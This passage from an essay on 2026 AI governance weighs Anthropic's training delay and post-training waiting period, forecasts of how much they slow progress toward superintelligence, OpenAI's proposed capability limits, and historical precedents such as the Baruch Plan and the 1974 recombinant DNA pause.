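The effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably much smaller, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect, but even an effect several times as large would amount to weeks at most.

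A second measure may matter more if Anthropic keeps it up. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period, if used throughout | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days to superintelligence |
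| 60 days | For 60 to 90 days: about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days to superintelligence |

The second set of figures comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). It uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two estimates are not independent. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

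Amodei opposes a complete stop, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, as More and Kurzweil had in 2000, and he also believes companies can build it safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research at once to show China that the United States was serious, try to negotiate a slowdown, and resume only if China was determined to race. Amodei's case depends heavily on companies being able to build AI safely. If they can't, building it first does not protect anyone. More's warning about unilateral disarmament had the same weakness.

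OpenAI made a broader proposal on the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest using perplexity as the measure, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of ten is about as unsure as someone choosing at random among ten equally likely options, and a lower score means better prediction.

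They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit. It also does not specify who would check the companies or what would happen to one that cheated. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a shared measure would be a useful start. But a limit that can always be raised is closer to the loosening of the NIH rules than to relinquishment.

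| Measure | What stops | For how long | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous atomic work outside an international authority | Permanently | The authority | Fixed in advance, with no veto |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Two types of experiment, worldwide | About seven months | Mostly colleagues | None in most countries |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Pretraining of one company's next model | At least six weeks | The company | None |
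| Anthropic's waiting period, 2026 | One company's use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | The company | None |
| OpenAI's proposal, 2026 | Progress past agreed limits, at all leading laboratories | Until safeguards are sufficient | Not specified | Not specified |

The pause of 1974 had no penalties in most places either, and it held, but it covered everyone who could do the experiments, while Anthropic's measures cover one company, whose competitors can go on training. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Amodei compared such evaluators to bank regulators. The political scientist David Karpf doubts that this will be enough. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

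Amodei's proposed law would partly answer this objection, because it would let the government block a model's training inside a company as well as its release. The NIH never had such power over private companies in the 1970s. But the law would not bind China, and by Amodei's figures, a slowdown of more than 6 to 12 months would use up the American lead.
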